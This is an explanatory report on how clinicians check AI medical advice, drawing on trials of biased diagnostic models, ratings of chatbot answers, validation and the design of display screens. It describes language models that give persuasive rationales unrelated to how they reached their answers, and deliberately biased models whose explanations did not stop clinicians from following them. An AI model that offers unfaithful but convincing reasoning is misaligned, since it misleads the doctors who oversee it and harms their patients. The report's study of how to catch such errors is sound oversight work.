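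Persuasive explanations may mislead clinicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though they contained a fair number of errors.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics that provides good evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale. Software did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. However, this comparison could easily miss a few wrong suggestions that doctors accepted.

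### Explanations of a biased image model

The best-known trial of explanations, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), predates the widespread clinical use of language models. Clinicians each reviewed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw an AI model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

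Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a summary of the trial, reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over baseline when a standard model's predictions came with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points with a biased model, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

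The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed that the models focused on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. So an explanation can reveal a bad reason without leading the clinician to reject the advice.

That lesson probably applies to language models too, but the effect may be larger or smaller. The trial's explanations highlighted areas of an image, and the reader had to work out why those areas mattered. A written reason such as "The patient is 84, so the dose is 2.5 mg" is much easier to check against a drug label. But a language model can also write a convincing medical reason that had nothing to do with its answer, and the doctor would then see nothing wrong with the explanation.

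### How doctors and lay people rate the same answers

Patients have even less information than doctors for judging an answer. Afolabi and colleagues tested models' stated reasons and also asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to 30 questions from a public medical forum. The answers appeared in random order without the models' names. The physicians rated accuracy, completeness, logical consistency, urgency and potential harm. The lay raters, whose average age was about 25, rated how trustworthy, understandable and actionable the answers were.

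Physicians distinguished more clearly between the models than lay people did (on a scale of 1 to 5):

| Model | Accuracy, rated by physicians | Trustworthiness, rated by lay people | Ease of understanding, rated by lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 4.03 | 3.98 | 3.83 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.91 | 4.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 3.83 | 4.20 |

Lay people trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians considered them more accurate (correlation 0.47). For ChatGPT and Claude, trust had little or no relationship to accuracy (0.03 and 0.12). ChatGPT's more accurate answers tended to seem harder to understand (−0.37). With only 30 answers per model and 45 correlations in all, a couple of these results could easily be due to chance.

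Neither the physicians nor the lay raters agreed closely among themselves. The reliability of the averaged scores was 0.49 for physicians and 0.50 for lay people, where 1 is perfect. That implies a reliability of only about 0.16 for a single physician and 0.09 for a single lay person, so a hospital that asks one doctor to approve a model's answers will learn little about what other doctors would think.

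None of the physicians' ratings could measure faithfulness, although Afolabi and colleagues describe them as an assessment of it. An answer can be accurate, complete and logical even if the model reached it by a shortcut.

### How long checking takes

Few studies have directly measured how long checking takes in a clinic. The closest guide is probably an estimate by Chanda and colleagues that a session of 16 questions would take 20 to 30 minutes, or 75 to 113 seconds per question. In that time, a physician would answer the question, read and rate up to five passages, and reconsider. The estimate is for short questions with highlighted text, so checking a full guideline would take longer.

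The type of reference greatly affects how long it takes to check. A computer can look up a PMID in under 10 seconds, as Ahmed and colleagues point out, while a reference that gives only an author and year takes minutes to trace and check. Even with a PMID, someone still has to read the article. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, researchers took 10 to 60 minutes per review to evaluate and fact-check the models' answers.

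Using a language model doesn't necessarily save clinicians enough time to check its output. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared access to a language model with conventional resources alone in a trial with 50 physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model averaged 519 seconds per case and those without it averaged 565, a difference that chance could explain. Their diagnostic scores were also similar, at 76% and 74%. A later trial on treatment decisions, cited in *AI Consilium*, found that physicians using GPT-4 scored better but took longer.

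Doctors may also be more likely to skip a check when it is difficult. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. If so, a doctor given a link to a whole drug label could depend on the model more than one given a link to the dosing paragraph.

### The case for validation over explanation

Since explanations often fail to help, some scholars argue that medicine should rely on testing instead. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and still don't fully understand how lithium works, but had good evidence that both drugs helped. London argues that medicine should likewise judge AI by its accuracy in careful tests.

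*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that explanations of individual cases can mislead. For example, a heat map can show which part of an image affected a model's output, but not how. The paper considers explanation methods more useful for auditing a model's general behaviour, and recommends thorough validation before doctors rely on a model. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) criticises explaining a complex model with a second, simpler one, because the simpler model gives reasons that fit the output but may not be how the complex model produced it.

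All three works predate medical chatbots that write their own reasons, but the objection also applies to those chatbots, because a written rationale can be just as misleading.

Data from Chanda and colleagues partly support this side. By their counts, CORA was right in 87.5% of cases, while physicians using it were right in 82.6%, so they would have done better by accepting every answer. But accepting every answer from Jabbour and colleagues' biased models would have led to very poor results. Clinicians in that trial couldn't reliably tell good advice from bad, but testing the models on known cases could have done so beforehand.

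In the apixaban case, validation can reveal that the model wrongly halves the dose for old patients, even if the model gives no explanation. Suppose the hospital tests the model on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are 80 or over and meet no other criterion for a lower dose. A model that halves the dose based on age alone would give all 100 the wrong dose, but it could still score about 90% overall. The hospital would see the problem if it scored those 100 patients separately.

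Validation has limits too. The hospital can only test the model on patient groups that someone thought to include. The vendor may also change the model at any time, whereas a drug keeps the same composition after its trial. For the patient who keeps falling, there is no known correct answer to score the model against, so the hospital would have to compare strokes, bleeds and deaths in patients treated with and without the model's advice. That would take a large trial and probably years.

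### The case for explanation

Defenders of explanation make four main arguments, and each asks for something slightly different.

People can't challenge advice effectively if they don't know what it is based on. If the software recommends 2.5 mg for the 75 kg patient, the doctor can contest that using the patient's weight and the label's dosing rule, however the model arrived at it. The argument for explanation is stronger for the patient who keeps falling. If the software advises against an anticoagulant and the chart includes a fall that happened to someone else, the patient needs to see that the model received that entry. A faithful rationale would also show whether the entry affected the advice, though the hospital could find this out by correcting the chart and running the model again.

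Under informed consent, patients are entitled to understand a treatment before they agree to it. For apixaban, that means understanding the risks of stroke and bleeding, and the alternatives. A patient might reasonably also want to know that the doctor used a model and how well it performs for people in their eighties. The doctor can learn how well it performs from validation results, but not from a description of the model's reasoning.

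The strongest argument for explanations concerns unusual patients, because a test set may contain few people like them. If a patient takes ketoconazole and the rationale doesn't mention it, a doctor who knows that it interacts with the recommended drug can step in. The trials give reason to doubt that doctors will do this reliably, but they don't show that doctors never do. For a patient with a rare combination of conditions, there may be no better safeguard.

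A doctor who signs a prescription should be able to defend it. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of general practice trainees in Germany, most participants consistently said that the decision remained the doctor's. Three also described cases in which they had risked being strongly influenced by a model. "The software is right 95% of the time" is a reason, and London would accept it if the tests were sound, but it is a poor answer to a patient who asks why their dose wasn't adjusted for their weight.

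When a rule determines a dose, these arguments mostly support requiring a justification, which a doctor can check without knowing how the model computed the dose. The three critics are therefore right to prioritize validation over explanation here, provided that the hospital tests the model on the relevant groups of patients and the doctor can still see the inputs.

For the patient who keeps falling, validation is not currently enough. The doctor and patient have to weigh competing reasons, and a model's rationale can help by raising considerations they had missed. They should treat it as a list of points to consider, since it may not reflect why the model gave its advice.

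### What to put on the screen

When the doctor is choosing an apixaban dose, the software should show the recommended dose beside the passage that determines it, with all three criteria visible. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested a similar idea for summaries of patient records in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*. Clicking on a sentence in a summary opens the original note beside it and highlights the best-matching sentence.

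The 46 participants, who ranged from medical students to senior doctors, liked the software and gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. Some said it saved time, but the study didn't measure time or whether they caught any errors. The software classed a sentence as "verified" if its similarity to the source was above a fixed score. Since similarity is a poor guide to whether a source supports a medical rule, the hospital shouldn't display this label without properly checking that the source supports the sentence.

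An interface can also mark unsupported statements. *PaperTrail* (2026) compared an interface that links claims to evidence with an ordinary one, for questions about research papers. Its 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the linked version, but how much they relied on the model did not clearly change. This gap between trust and reliance is a good reason to measure what doctors do with a display as well as what they say about it.

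Other designs are meant to show how far to trust the whole answer. OpenEvidence (2026) now displays the strength of the cited evidence beneath each answer. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial planned to start in January 2026 with 50 physicians. The nudges are a reminder of the model's usual accuracy and a coloured confidence signal on each case.

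| Display choice | Apixaban example | Evidence from readers |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive passage beside the claim | The two-of-three rule next to "2.5 mg" | Clinicians found a similar display easy to use; effect on errors not measured |
| Mark on unsupported statements | "No source found" beside a claim about bleeding | Less trust but no clear change in reliance in *PaperTrail*, which did not test clinical decisions |
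| Missing data | "No medication list" above the dose | None in these studies |
| Strength of evidence | "Observational study" beside a claim about deaths | None in these studies |
| Confidence signal for each case | Amber for the patient who keeps falling | Trial registered, no results yet |
| Doctor's own answer first | Doctor enters a dose before seeing the model's | All of Chanda and colleagues' physicians did this, so there was no comparison |

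Warning doctors about missing data is worth testing soon. It is easy to implement, and unlike a rationale, it doesn't depend on the model describing itself accurately, because ordinary code can check whether the chart has a medication list. The warning should appear above the dose, where a doctor in a hurry will see it. Too many warnings would be counterproductive, so the hospital should limit them to missing data that could change the prescription.

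### Measuring whether doctors catch planted errors

The hospital can compare displays without risk to patients by planting errors in simulated cases. It might give doctors 40 cases, eight with a wrong recommendation, and randomly assign each doctor to a display. In one of the eight, the recommendation could be 2.5 mg for the 75 kg patient. Some doctors would see this dose with the correct label section, some with the passage on hip replacement and some with no source, which would separate the effect of the citation from that of the advice.

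Three results matter for each display:

- the share of wrong recommendations that doctors reject
- the share of correct recommendations that they accept
- the time they take

A display that makes doctors reject every recommendation would score perfectly on the first measure but would be useless. Average accuracy can't replace the first two measures, because it can rise even when doctors get worse at catching the model's mistakes.

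The hospital needs about 90 decisions on wrong recommendations for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% of errors caught to 70%. It needs somewhat more if each doctor makes several of these decisions, since decisions by one doctor tend to be alike. If each doctor reviews eight wrong recommendations, the hospital needs at least 12 doctors for each display.

Doctors who know that a fifth of the recommendations are wrong will be more alert than they would be on the ward. Starting with a run of correct cases, as in the mammogram study, would make the test more realistic. The hospital should repeat the test after doctors have used the software for several months and had time to get used to it being right.
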